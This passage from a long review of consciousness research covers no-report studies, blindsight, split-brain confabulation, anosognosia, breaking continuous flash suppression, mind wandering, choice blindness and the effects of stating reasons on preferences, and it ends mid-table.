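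A brain wave called the P3b, which many researchers had taken as a sign of conscious access, appeared only when people had to report the faces. An earlier wave, at about 250 to 300 milliseconds over frontal and central parts of the scalp, appeared even without reports and increased sharply at the delays where faces became visible. The P3b therefore seems to depend on the task, and the earlier wave may reflect awareness.

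Sergent and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about sounds. When people heard vowels but had no task to do with them, the wave resembling a P3b disappeared, and so did activity in an area that helps prepare movements. But the two-state pattern remained, with activity in temporal and lower prefrontal areas. The experimenters sometimes interrupted to ask what was on people's minds, and 19 per cent of the time people said it was the sound. Brain activity after the sound predicted these answers better than chance. Seven people who had never done the reporting task showed the same pattern, so it was probably not a habit left over from reporting.

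Neither experiment eliminates everything people do after seeing or hearing something. Participants may silently name a face or wonder about it because they are bored. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026) adds that scalp recordings and brain scans may miss small groups of active neurons. Electrodes in animals have detected prefrontal signals for perceived stimuli even when the animals make no report, although such studies typically use only two highly trained monkeys.

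The dispute matters more for experience than for access. If someone could have described a face when asked, it was accessible to her even if she never reported it. Removing the report can therefore show which activity comes from reporting, but it doesn't remove access. Frontal activity isn't a reliable sign of access, since unseen stimuli also activated prefrontal areas in *No Selective Attentional Shift despite Prefrontal Activation during a Working-Memory Task*.

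### Changing the brain directly

Surgeons sometimes stimulate the brain electrically while a patient is awake. *Understanding the neural bases of bodily self-consciousness* describes patients who, when stimulated, saw flashes, heard voices, or felt that they were falling or had left their bodies. In *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, patients reported changes in their experience when researchers stimulated areas near the midline of the brain, but rarely when the researchers only pretended to. These results show that brain activity can cause conscious content, but not what that content then causes, because the current also affects the area's other functions.

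Milder stimulation can improve conscious perception, as Chanes, Chica and colleagues (2012) found in *Manipulation of Pre-Target Activity on the Right Frontal Eye Field* when they stimulated a frontal area just before a target appeared. But this area helps direct attention and eye movements, so the stimulation may have strengthened the visual signal by improving attention.

Stimulating the prefrontal cortex has similarly mixed effects. In *Alteration of hypnotic experience following transcranial electrical stimulation*, Perri and Di Filippo (2022) randomly assigned 33 people to receive either a weak inhibitory current over the left prefrontal cortex or sham stimulation. The real current made people 15.4 per cent more hypnotisable, but it also changed their self-awareness and how absorbed they became.

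Cooling a brain area switches it off more completely, and the effect is reversible. In 1970 Joaquín Fuster and Garrett Alexander cooled the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember for several seconds where an experimenter had put food. The monkeys made more mistakes until the cortex warmed up again. They had presumably seen the food clearly, so the cooling seems to have affected what they could do with the information afterwards.

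People with extensive damage to the prefrontal cortex on both sides often stop doing things unprompted, or keep repeating an action after it stops making sense. Some neurologists take this as a loss of conscious engagement with the world. Others point to patients who had large parts of their frontal lobes removed and seemed to perceive normally, such as one Donald Hebb and Wilder Penfield described in 1940. But that patient probably kept a good deal of frontal cortex. When a patient with severe damage doesn't answer a question, it is also hard to tell whether she can't access the answer or has no drive to give it.

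Damage to the right parietal lobe often causes neglect, in which people ignore things on their left. In 1988 John Marshall and Peter Halligan showed a woman with neglect two drawings of a house, one with flames coming from its left side. She said the houses were the same, but when they asked her which she would rather live in, she usually chose the one that wasn't burning. The flames seem to have influenced her preference even though she couldn't report them. Later patients were less consistent, and some preferred the burning house.

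None of these interventions changes access alone, because the areas involved also support attention, memory and the initiation of action.

### Blindsight

People with blindsight, who have damage to V1, come closer than most patients to losing only conscious access. According to *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight*, some can detect objects in the blind part of their visual field, move their eyes towards them, distinguish letters, colours or directions of movement, and recognise facial expressions.

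Experimenters usually prompt these responses by telling the patient that something has appeared and insisting on a guess. Without a prompt, patients rarely act on what they cannot see. A thirsty patient, for example, doesn't reach for a glass of water. The experimenter's instruction may serve one function that access normally serves, alerting the patient to something worth responding to.

Some responses to unseen information, however, need no prompt. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described a man known as TN, who had lost V1 on both sides and was blind by ordinary tests. When they asked him to walk along a corridor without his stick, he avoided the boxes and chairs in his way. Unseen information can therefore guide an action that has already begun, though it may be less able to start a new one.

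Some researchers think blindsight patients have faint conscious vision and are reluctant to say so. Signal detection theory shows how this could happen. Suppose an object raises a patient's internal signal by one standard deviation. If she has to choose which of two places contains the object, she will be right 76 per cent of the time. But if she says "yes, I saw something" only when the signal is two standard deviations above its average level with no object, she will say yes on 16 per cent of the trials with an object. She would look like someone with blindsight, even though she based both kinds of answer on the same signal.

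Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, used a measure that allows for such caution. They tested two monkeys with damage to V1 on one side. In the affected visual field, the monkeys were more sensitive when choosing a stimulus's location than when indicating whether one was there. Their sensitivity in the two tasks was similar for faint stimuli on the normal side, so neither caution nor weak vision in general fully explains the difference. But as *Protocol for making an animal model of “blindsight” in macaque monkeys* acknowledges, monkeys can't say whether they were aware of anything.

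Even if blindsight is unconscious, it is only indirect evidence of feedback, because the damage also weakens vision. A patient might hesitate to act on such poor information even if she were aware of it.

### Split-brain patients

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. In these patients, a picture flashed on the left goes mainly to the right hemisphere, which usually can't produce speech. The left hemisphere controls speech but may have no information about the picture.

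In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient, P.S., a chicken's claw on his right and a snowy scene on his left. He then chose related pictures from a set, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed. He didn't mention the snow. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which uses whatever information it has to make up explanations for what the person does.

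P.S.'s answer was confabulation, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons. He chose the shovel for a reason he couldn't report, and he explained the choice using only information he could report. The experiment doesn't show whether believing the explanation affected what he did afterwards.

The interpreter is also less well established than the story suggests. P.S. was unusual because his right hemisphere understood language and could spell out answers, so his results are weak evidence about other split-brain patients. The experiment also doesn't show whether explaining one's behaviour is a special function of the left hemisphere or what people generally do when asked for a reason they don't know.

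A more basic dispute is whether the surgery divides consciousness at all. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients who could report the presence and position of objects anywhere in their visual field, answering in words or with either hand. But the patients could not compare an object on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that perception was divided but consciousness was not. Gazzaniga and others have replied that some fibres may survive the operation or connect the hemispheres by another route. They add that one hemisphere can pick up cues from movements the other produces, such as a slight shift of the eyes. If they are right, a correct spoken answer doesn't prove that the speaking hemisphere had access to the picture itself.

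### Unawareness of paralysis

Some people who are paralysed on one side of the body after a stroke don't know it, a condition called anosognosia for hemiplegia. They may insist that they can move the paralysed arm, or say they have just moved it. The condition is one of the best opportunities to study how an inaccurate self-model harms people, because the patients are wrong about something that affects nearly everything they do.

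In 1995 V. S. Ramachandran offered patients a choice between a one-handed task and, for a larger reward, a two-handed task such as tying a shoelace. Patients who knew they were paralysed chose the one-handed task. Those with anosognosia, who were unaware of their paralysis, kept choosing the two-handed one, even after they had failed at it. But in 2010 Gianna Cocchini and colleagues found that some patients who denied their paralysis still approached two-handed tasks as if they had only one good hand, while others admitted it and behaved as if both hands worked. Information about the paralysis may therefore guide a patient's movements without being available for report.

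Anosognosia is common in the first days after a stroke. In the Copenhagen Stroke Study (Palle Møller Pedersen and colleagues, 1996), it affected about 21 per cent of 566 patients. In 2001 Adina Hartman-Maeir and colleagues found it in about a quarter of 46 patients who had reached rehabilitation. At discharge, none of the unaware patients reliably took safety precautions, and at follow-up all of them needed help with everyday activities.

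Unawareness may itself hinder recovery, since someone who thinks she can walk may get up without help and fall, and may see no point in physiotherapy. But patients with anosognosia also tend to have larger lesions, which could explain their worse outcomes. Suppose that awareness makes no difference, and that 80 per cent of people with large lesions remain dependent on others, compared with 30 per cent of people with small ones. If 90 per cent of the unaware patients and 30 per cent of the aware patients have large lesions, then 75 per cent of the unaware patients will remain dependent, against 45 per cent of the aware ones, a 30-point gap due entirely to lesion size.

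The Copenhagen team still found worse outcomes in unaware patients after adjusting for stroke severity. In 2005 Bernardo Gialanella and colleagues found that patients with both neglect and anosognosia recovered less than patients with neglect alone. These results make it more likely that unawareness itself does harm, but patients with the same neglect can still have different lesions, and researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured.

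A more informative test would change a patient's awareness while the lesion stayed the same. Cold water in the left ear sometimes makes patients briefly acknowledge their paralysis, though it also temporarily reduces neglect. In 2009 Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues described a woman who recognised that she was paralysed as soon as she watched a video of herself, and who remained aware of it afterwards. These studies were small and measured awareness, not recovery. Researchers could find out how much of the harm comes from being unaware of the paralysis by randomly assigning enough patients to watch such a video or not, then counting falls and measuring progress in rehabilitation.

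## Which contents reach awareness, and how far the selection is biased

Healthy people, like patients with anosognosia, can't report much of what their brains process. In theory, a less useful thought can beat a more useful one in the competition for conscious access. To find out which contents actually reach awareness, psychologists have hidden pictures from people, shown them distracting films, and interrupted them to ask what they were thinking about.

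### What gives a content priority

When someone works out 12 × 13 in her head, a method occurs to her, such as 10 × 13 plus 2 × 13, and then the numbers 130, 26 and 156. She isn't aware of choosing that method over others, or of how she got from 10 × 13 to 130. Sklar and colleagues conclude from examples like this that people are conscious of the inputs and outputs of their thinking, but never of the processes in between. Those processes must also determine which contents become conscious.

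According to one review of the evidence, three main factors affect which contents reach awareness. The first is the strength of the stimulus, such as its brightness or how suddenly it appears. The second is its relevance to the person's needs, goals and emotions. The third is mental accessibility, meaning how easily the mind can activate a representation because it is familiar or because something related has just come to mind. The brain doesn't need a special mechanism to weigh these factors. The eye's structure, for example, already favours whatever falls at the centre of gaze.

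Alais, Coorey and colleagues (2024), in *A new ‘CFS tracking’ paradigm reveals uniform suppression depth*, used the flashing patterns of continuous flash suppression to hide a picture and measured how its contrast affected whether people saw it. They repeatedly raised the contrast until people reported seeing the picture, then lowered it until they reported that it had gone. Once the picture was visible, its contrast had to fall by about 15 decibels, to less than a fifth of the level at which it had appeared, before it vanished. Between those two levels, whether people saw the picture depended on whether they were already seeing it. Part of this gap may come from slow responses, since the contrast kept changing until people pressed the key. But if thoughts behave similarly, it will be easier to keep a worry in mind than to bring it to mind.

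The psychologist Keith Payne describes an experiment on goals in Scientific American's *Your Hidden Censor*. He and his colleagues told white women that they would soon look through men's online profiles to choose a neighbour, a co-worker, a friend or a date. The women first watched a film of people passing basketballs and were told to keep their eyes on the ball. During the film a young man, either black or white, walked across the screen, and about two thirds of the women never saw him. Those who expected to choose a neighbour or co-worker noticed the black man and the white man equally often. Those who expected to choose a friend or a date noticed the white man more than twice as often as the black man. The men's appearance on film can't explain why the difference depended on the women's goals.

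The best-known example of accessibility is that people detect upright faces more easily than upside-down ones. *Minimal exposure durations reveal visual processing priorities for different stimulus attributes* (Lanfranco, Canales-Johnson and colleagues, 2024) used a display that can show a picture for less than a thousandth of a second. The 32 participants saw a face on one side and a scrambled version on the other, and said which side the face was on. They did better than chance from exposures of about 2 milliseconds, and did better with upright faces than with upside-down ones from 4.4 milliseconds. Turning a face upside down doesn't change its brightness or contrast, so upright faces probably had an advantage because people are used to them or are born with a tendency to look at them.

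Accessibility can also change from moment to moment. *Making the Invisible Visible* (Lupyan and Spivey, 2010) found that people detected a faint letter better if they had just heard its name, but seeing the letter beforehand did not help. *Unpredictive linguistic verbal cues accelerate congruent visual targets into awareness* (Paffen, Sahakian and colleagues, 2021) found that people saw a picture sooner after hearing a matching word, even when the words did not predict which picture would appear.

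These results are also evidence of feedback, because something people consciously heard changed what they became aware of next. Sklar and colleagues think every conscious content changes the priorities of the contents competing to follow it, and that this links separate contents into a train of thought. But the experiments cover only a few seconds, and hearing a word might prepare the visual system even if the person isn't conscious of the word.

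The account is weakened by the fact that its factors can conflict. Familiar things are accessible, but surprising things also attract attention. Sklar and colleagues admit that researchers don't yet understand how the factors interact, so it is easier to explain afterwards why something became conscious than to predict it. Some predictions have also failed. If familiarity helps, common words should become visible sooner than rare ones. In *Frequent Words Do Not Break Continuous Flash Suppression Differently from Infrequent*, Heyman and Moors (2014) found no difference between common and rare words, or between real and invented ones. The density of pixels in a word did affect how soon it became visible.

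### Fearful faces and flash suppression

Much of the evidence that threats have priority comes from a version of flash suppression called breaking continuous flash suppression. The hidden picture starts faint and grows stronger, and the experimenter measures how long it takes to become visible. In *Setting the tone* (Müller, Gerdes and Alpers, 2025), for example, a face faded in to the left or right of a cross, and as soon as people saw it, they pressed a key to show which side it was on. The 35 people in the analysis responded sooner to fearful faces than to neutral ones.

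Hedger, Gray and colleagues (2016), in *Are visual threats prioritized without awareness?*, combined 14 studies of this kind, with 501 participants, and found no overall advantage for threatening images, although researchers have often taken such studies to mean that the brain recognises a threat unconsciously and brings it into awareness sooner. The average effect was −0.14 standard deviations, which was not significant, but effects varied widely between kinds of image. The last column below converts each effect into the proportion of people who would see the threatening image sooner than a neutral one, assuming that the effect follows a bell curve across people.

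| Threatening image | Average effect | People who would see it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Fearful faces | 0.49 | 69% |
| Angry faces | −0.07 | 47% |
| Untrustworthy faces | −0.68 | 25% |
| Dominant faces | −0.96 | 17% |
| Negative words | −1.69 | 5% |

This pattern is strange for a threat detector, because angry faces had no advantage even though they threaten the viewer more directly than frightened ones. *Experimental evidence for visual prior entry of angry faces* used a different method, asking people which of several stimuli appeared first. Its two experiments, with 44 and 63 people, also found no advantage for angry faces, even when the participants were frightened themselves.

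Contrast may explain the result for fearful faces. Fear widens the eyes, exposing more white around the iris, and the added contrast makes the face easier to see. Hedger and colleagues found that the advantage was about as large when the faces were upside down, which makes expressions much harder to recognise. *On the use of continuous flash suppression* describes a similar result with faces that matched fearful ones in contrast and level of detail but that people did not recognise as fearful. When Lanfranco and colleagues showed faces very briefly without flashing patterns, fearful faces had no advantage, and the data favoured the absence of an effect by more than ten to one.

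In Webb and Hibbard's (2020) *Suppression durations for facial expressions under breaking continuous flash suppression*, the direction of the difference between fearful and neutral faces varied with how the experimenters matched contrast. When they matched physical contrast, 29 people saw fearful faces about half a second sooner than neutral ones, though this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When they matched apparent contrast, fearful faces took about a quarter of a second longer than neutral ones, which was also not significant.

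Contrast probably doesn't fully explain the results for every emotionally charged image. In binocular rivalry, each eye sees a different picture and awareness alternates between the two. Two rivalry studies in Hedger and colleagues' review paired neutral images with something unpleasant, and found that people still favoured the images given this unpleasant association. Payne describes another rivalry experiment, by Georg Alpers and Paul Pauli, in which people were more likely to see violent or erotic scenes first than neutral ones, and saw them for longer. But people in rivalry experiments sometimes see a patchwork of both pictures, and they may report the violent scene because it is the part they notice.

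*Breaking continuous flash suppression* (Gayet, Van der Stigchel and Paffen, 2014) distinguishes studies that compare different images from studies that show the same image in different circumstances. The second kind is much more informative here, because its results can't be due to differences in contrast between images.

Even if fearful faces become visible sooner only because of their contrast, the conscious sample could still be skewed towards them. Müller and colleagues point out that such a bias might have developed because it helps people detect threats. But the explanation affects which other contents we should expect to reach awareness. A process that recognised threats might also favour a quiet remark that the student took as an insult, whereas a preference for high-contrast images would not.

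The method also measures how long a picture takes to become visible, and a difference in that delay is not enough to make the sample skewed. In most trials every picture eventually becomes visible, so a fearful face that appears half a second early is not over-represented in what the person has seen by the end. A shorter delay also doesn't show that an image escapes suppression more easily. Alais and colleagues found that scrambled pictures needed 5.3 decibels more contrast than faces to become visible, but also disappeared at a correspondingly higher contrast, so the gap between appearing and disappearing was almost the same for all five kinds of image.

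### Missing what is in plain view

Outside the laboratory, people often miss things because they are attending to something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In an early study by Ulric Neisser, people counted the passes in a film of a ball game while a girl with an umbrella walked through the middle of the screen. According to Scientific American, 79 per cent of them did not notice her. In 1999 Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris used a person in a gorilla suit, and about half of their viewers missed it. Experts also miss things this way. In 2013 Trafton Drew and colleagues put a picture of a gorilla into some lung scans, and 20 of 24 radiologists looking for signs of cancer failed to report it.

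These rates differ so much because they depend on the task, the speed of the display and how closely the unexpected object resembles what people are looking for. They also depend on how experimenters ask people what they noticed. In recent experiments with thousands of people, Makaela Nartker and colleagues found that viewers who said they had noticed nothing unexpected could still guess the object's location or colour better than chance. As with blindsight, it is unclear whether they had glimpsed the object or were guessing without awareness.

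Someone counting passes doesn't need to notice a gorilla, so missing it may be an acceptable trade-off for counting accurately. The radiologists' failure is more worrying, because a doctor looking for one disease could miss signs of another in the same way.

### Rewards that no longer pay

Rewards can change what people notice. When Emily Balcetis and colleagues showed a letter to one eye and a number to the other, people tended to see whichever one could earn them extra lottery chances. This kind of selection helps people get what they want, but it becomes a problem if it continues after the rewards have stopped.

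In 2011 Brian Anderson, Patryk Laurent and Steven Yantis tested whether a colour that had earned people money would later distract them. People first searched for a red or green circle among circles of other colours. One target colour usually earned them 5 cents, and the other usually earned 1 cent. They then looked for the one shape that differed from the rest, when colour no longer mattered and there was no money to win. They still took about 16 milliseconds longer when one of the other shapes had the colour that used to earn the most. In 2013 Anderson and Yantis found that such colours could still distract people over six months later.

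The 16-millisecond delay was only about 2 per cent of the time people took to respond, but it brought no benefit. The shapes were all clearly visible, so the experiment measured attention, not conscious access. Sklar and colleagues cite evidence that the effect can extend to access. It comes from a study of the attentional blink, the brief period after noticing one item when people often miss the next. People were more likely to notice an item during this period if it had been relevant to an earlier task.

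### The stream of thought

An experimenter knows what else on the screen competes with a picture for awareness, but nobody has a list of everything a person might think about instead of a worry. Researchers study ordinary thinking with experience sampling, in which a phone or pager prompts people at random moments to report what was on their minds.

In a study published in 2010, Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert sampled the thoughts of 2,250 adults during daily life. People said they were thinking about something other than what they were doing in 46.9 per cent of the samples. When their minds wandered, 42.5 per cent of their thoughts were about pleasant topics, 31 per cent about neutral ones and 26.5 per cent about unpleasant ones, so unpleasant wandering made up about 12 per cent of all the samples. Studies like this seldom ask about threats specifically, so this is the closest figure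 available. It doesn't suggest that threats dominate most people's wandering thoughts.

Estimates of how much of the time people's minds wander depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2018 Paul Seli and colleagues offered people several degrees of attention to the task instead of a yes or no. Mind wandering took up from about 10 to 60 per cent of the time, depending on which answers the researchers counted.

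Thoughts about the future are much more common than thoughts about the past. In a 2011 laboratory study by Benjamin Baird and colleagues, nearly half of people's off-task thoughts were about the future and far fewer were about the past. Roy Baumeister and colleagues found a similar imbalance in several thousand reports from daily life, where many of the thoughts about the future involved planning. Thoughts about the present were also frequent.

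Depression seems to change this pattern. In 2016 Ferdinand Hoffmann and colleagues gave an easy task to about 25 people with major depression and a similar number without it, and interrupted them to ask about their thoughts. The depressed people's minds wandered more, and their thoughts were more negative and more often about themselves and the past. Anxiety is more closely associated with worry about the future. In a 2001 study by Jean-Bernard Dupuy and colleagues, people with generalised anxiety disorder estimated that they worried for about five hours a day, compared with less than one hour for people without it.

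Such differences could have several causes. A depressed person may have more to be unhappy about, or may describe the same thought more negatively. Low mood may also bring up sad memories, which may in turn lower mood. Interrupting people to ask for their thoughts can't separate these causes by itself. Psychologists have tried to separate some of them by training people to direct attention away from threats.

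Experience sampling also has all the limitations of self-report. People have to classify a thought they may not have noticed until the prompt came, and admit to thoughts they might prefer to keep private. More fundamentally, the method collects only thoughts that reached conscious access, so it can't show what was left out.

### Biased compared with what

Contrast, goals, familiarity and past rewards all influence which contents reach awareness, so the selection is clearly not random. Whether it is biased depends on what one compares the selected contents with, and there are at least three reasonable comparisons.

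One comparison is between the contents of awareness and what happens in the world. The student's thoughts are biased in this sense because awkward conversations take up a far larger share of them than of her day. Lucas LaFreniere and Michelle Newman came close to measuring this bias in 2020. They had 29 people with generalised anxiety disorder write down their worries when prompted, and later check which had come true. About 91 per cent had not. Someone who estimated how often things go wrong from how often she worried about them would be much too pessimistic. But worrying about something with a 9 per cent chance of happening may be sensible if it would be a disaster, just as imagining rare disasters more often than they occur can improve decisions. The study also didn't record the many things that went wrong, or right, that participants hadn't thought about beforehand.

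The second comparison, and the one the sampling claim is about, is between what reaches awareness and what the brain processed. The best evidence comes from brief displays, because the experimenter knows what the person was shown, though not how fully the brain processed it. The women who missed the black man in Payne's film may have processed him as fully as the white man, with he alone failing to reach awareness at the last step. Or their goal may have weakened his effect on the visual system much earlier, in which case their awareness might have been a fair sample of the little that remained. To tell these apart, experimenters would have to record how strongly the brain responded to each man, as van Vugt and colleagues did for faint circles in monkeys. Nobody has made this comparison for a day's thoughts, and no current method measures how much unconscious processing goes to threats, plans,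 memories and everything else, as the comparison would require.

The third comparison is with what the person needs to know for her goals. Researchers can measure this fairly easily for a single task, as in Anderson's experiment, where the old rewards made people slower at the new task. It is much harder to measure for a whole life. A student who spends a lecture planning her weekend will remember less of the lecture and may have a better weekend, so whether her planning was bad for her goals depends on how much she values each. The hours she spends thinking about the awkward conversation could be worthwhile if they led her to apologise. They are harder to defend if she has already decided there is nothing to apologise for and still can't stop thinking about it.

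## Experiments that alter a person's account of themselves or what they attend to

Watching the student brood can't show whether her brooding affects how she treats people. To test such effects, psychologists have changed what people think about, or what they believe about themselves, and then measured their behavior. They have misled people about their own choices, asked them to list reasons, and trained them to look away from threats.

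These studies bear more directly on feedback than any others on healthy people. The experimenter usually decides at random whose thoughts to change, so a hidden common cause can't easily explain the results. One weakness, shared with the studies of plans, is that people who become conscious of something new also receive new information.

### Mistaken reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people can't simply observe their reasons. If they could, it would be hard to mislead them about those reasons. In one of the paper's studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it.

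In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked to name a detergent. Learning such pairs doubled the rate of related answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain their behaviour look for a plausible cause, much as a stranger would. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job application and judge the applicant. The experimenters varied details such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee at her interview. The women then said how each detail had affected their judgements. Other people, who had not read the application, predicted how such details would affect their own. For judgements of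 intelligence, both groups were almost exactly right. For how much they liked the applicant, the readers' accounts correlated −0.31 with the true effects and 0.89 with the other group's predictions.

In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks think Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers the wrong question in the stockings study. Shoppers usually looked at the pairs from left to right. If they kept preferring the latest pair as long as it seemed no worse than the one before, they would end up with the last pair, and "quality" would be an honest description of how they decided. Newell and Shanks also cite later studies in which people predicted their own responses better than observers did. Nisbett and Wilson themselves say they deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking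 foolish.

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon propose that people can report what they were attending to while it is still in short-term memory. People have to infer the answer if an experimenter asks about something they never attended to. Reports should therefore be most accurate when people describe specific thoughts during a task or straight afterwards. In one experiment Ericsson and Simon cite, people said which pile they would put a card in and then put it there on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

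On this account, the student can probably say accurately that she was thinking about the conversation at lunch, but her explanation of why she kept thinking about it is much more likely to be a guess.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

If people infer their reasons afterwards, they might also give reasons for a choice they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested this with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). The experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then put both photographs face down and slid the chosen one to the participant, who picked it up and explained the choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a hidden duplicate to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

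The 120 participants noticed only 13 per cent of the switches at the time, and no more than 26 per cent including those they mentioned later. They noticed more when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked, but making the two faces less similar did not help. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

People explained the switched choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some praised a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. These explanations must be confabulations, like those of the split-brain patient P.S., though these people had intact brains. Others described the face they had really chosen, mentioning a smile, for example, while holding a picture of a solemn woman, so some trace of the original choice could survive. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson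 and colleagues (2010) extended the method to supermarket shoppers who had chosen between jams or teas.

Pupil measurements suggest that most people who don't mention the switch failed to notice it, rather than noticing and being too polite to say so. Pupils tend to widen when someone is surprised, and Johansson and Hall's group found that people's pupils widened when they reported a switch but not when they did not report it.

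How often people object varies, though. In *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task*, Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson (2015) ran the experiment on a computer and gave participants the option of clicking that they actually preferred the other face. Participants rejected 63 per cent of the switches. The experiment also used different faces, so the extra option may not explain the whole difference.

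### Coming to like the substitute

Psychologists have long claimed that people like something more once they have chosen it. In the usual experiment, people rated several paintings, chose between two they had rated about equally, and then rated them all again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen painting and fall for the rejected one. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that the same thing happens when people give both ratings before they choose, so the choice can't be the cause. They argued that a single rating is an imprecise measure of what someone likes. A person who prefers painting A may rate both paintings equally the first time, but is likely to choose A and to rate it higher the second time.

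The card trick avoids this problem because the experimenter decides which face people think they chose. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) had 40 people choose from the same pairs twice, with switches only in the first round. People chose the same face again 93 per cent of the time when there had been no switch, but only 57 per cent of the time after a switch. The second figure includes switches that people noticed. Counting only unnoticed switches could make the effect look larger, because people may be less likely to notice a switch when they had no strong preference.

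People also looked longer at the rejected face after a switch, and familiarity can make a face more attractive. The team tested this in a second experiment by openly handing some people the rejected face for ten seconds.

| What people held after choosing | Chose the same face again |
|---|---|
| Their chosen face, which they explained choosing | 83% |
| The rejected face, which they believed they had chosen | 62% |
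| Their chosen face, for ten seconds | 88% |
| The rejected face, which they knew they had rejected | 78% |

Participants' belief that they had chosen the face had a larger effect than looking at it. But looking may account for up to half of the switch's effect, since it lowered consistency by 10 points, compared with 22 for the switch. The 10-point drop was not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups who held the rejected face was only just significant, and each group had only 20 people.

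Memory provides another explanation. Pärnamets and his co-authors later showed people one face from each pair alongside a new one. After unnoticed switches, people recognised the old face 89 per cent of the time, about as often as usual, so they had taken in the faces. But they were right about whether they had originally chosen that face only 44 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent when there had been no switch. People choosing a second time may therefore pick the face they wrongly remember choosing, without liking it any better.

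The ratings provide some evidence against this. At the end of the first of the two 2013 experiments, people rated each face by itself. They gave rejected faces 5.2 out of 10 after a switch and 4.6 otherwise. But someone who thinks she chose a face may rate it highly just to be consistent. Either way, a false belief about a past choice changed later answers, but it is less clear that the belief changed what people found attractive.

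Preferences might also change without conscious memory of choosing. In 2001 Matthew Lieberman and colleagues reported that patients with amnesia came to prefer what they had chosen, but their experiment had the flaw that Chen and Risen identified. Tali Sharot and colleagues avoided it by asking people to choose between two holiday destinations that had supposedly flashed up too briefly to see. The display had contained only nonsense symbols. People rated a destination more highly after the experimenters told them they had "chosen" it, and some of these changes lasted up to three years.

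### Political opinions a week later

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tried the method on political opinions, which people are supposed to hold more firmly. In their first experiment, 140 people used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 proposals, such as putting the state back in charge of schools. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only had to read these answers aloud, and the other half also had to explain them. Participants could change any answer that looked wrong, and they corrected 48 per cent of the altered ones.

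They answered the same questions on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week. The table gives the percentage of answers on the opposite side of the scale from the person's original answer.

| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered answers that people accepted | 73% | 41% |
| Altered answers that people corrected | 10% | 10% |
| Unaltered answers | 11% | 12% |

The top row probably exaggerates the effect, because people tended to accept alterations to answers they had been less sure of. Comparing all the altered answers with the unaltered ones is fairer, since the answers to alter were chosen at random. This comparison shows a modest effect. On a 100-point scale, altering an answer moved people's later opinions about 13 points towards the other side within minutes, and the shift had shrunk to about 5 points a week later.

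Strandberg and colleagues also conclude that making up reasons strengthens the new opinion. Among the altered answers that people accepted, the immediate shift in opinion was about 10 points larger when people had explained them. But people who had to explain their answers also corrected more of the altered ones (53 per cent against 44), so the ones they still accepted may have been those they cared about least. When all the altered answers are included, explaining them added only 3 points to the shift, a difference that was not statistically significant. A second experiment with 232 people replicated the findings, but comparing only the accepted answers there would have the same problem.

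Participants may also have wanted to look consistent, though that is less likely a week later, on a new questionnaire that mixed the old questions with others. A change in behavior would be more convincing. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, experimenters falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe it, and they ate less egg salad, even four months later. But the experimenters could not randomly assign who believed the suggestion, and people who already disliked egg salad may have accepted it more easily.

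### Reasons that are easy to state

Ericsson and Simon's theory also predicts that people's thinking will change little when they say their thoughts aloud, but may change when they have to report something they would otherwise have ignored. Asking them for reasons can easily have this effect.

In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked 49 students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who simply tasted the jams correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.55 on average, compared with 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. In a second study, students who analysed their reasons were less likely to choose the university courses that others had rated highly.

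Experts may not be the right judges of what a student will enjoy, so in 1993 Wilson and colleagues let women choose a poster to take home and later asked how satisfied they were with it. Some posters showed well-known paintings and others were humorous. In the control group, 5 per cent took a humorous poster, compared with 36 per cent of those who had first described why they liked or disliked each one. About three weeks later, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the control group.

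Wilson's explanation is that the reasons people can state are a skewed sample of what affects them. People give reasons that sound plausible and are easy to put into words, then adjust their opinion to fit those reasons. It is easier to say why a picture of a cat is funny than why the colours in a Monet are pleasing. Suppose someone's liking for each poster is the sum of these invented scores.

| | Easy to put into words | Hard to put into words | Total |
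|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | −1 | +5 | +4 |
| Cat | +2 | −1 | +1 |

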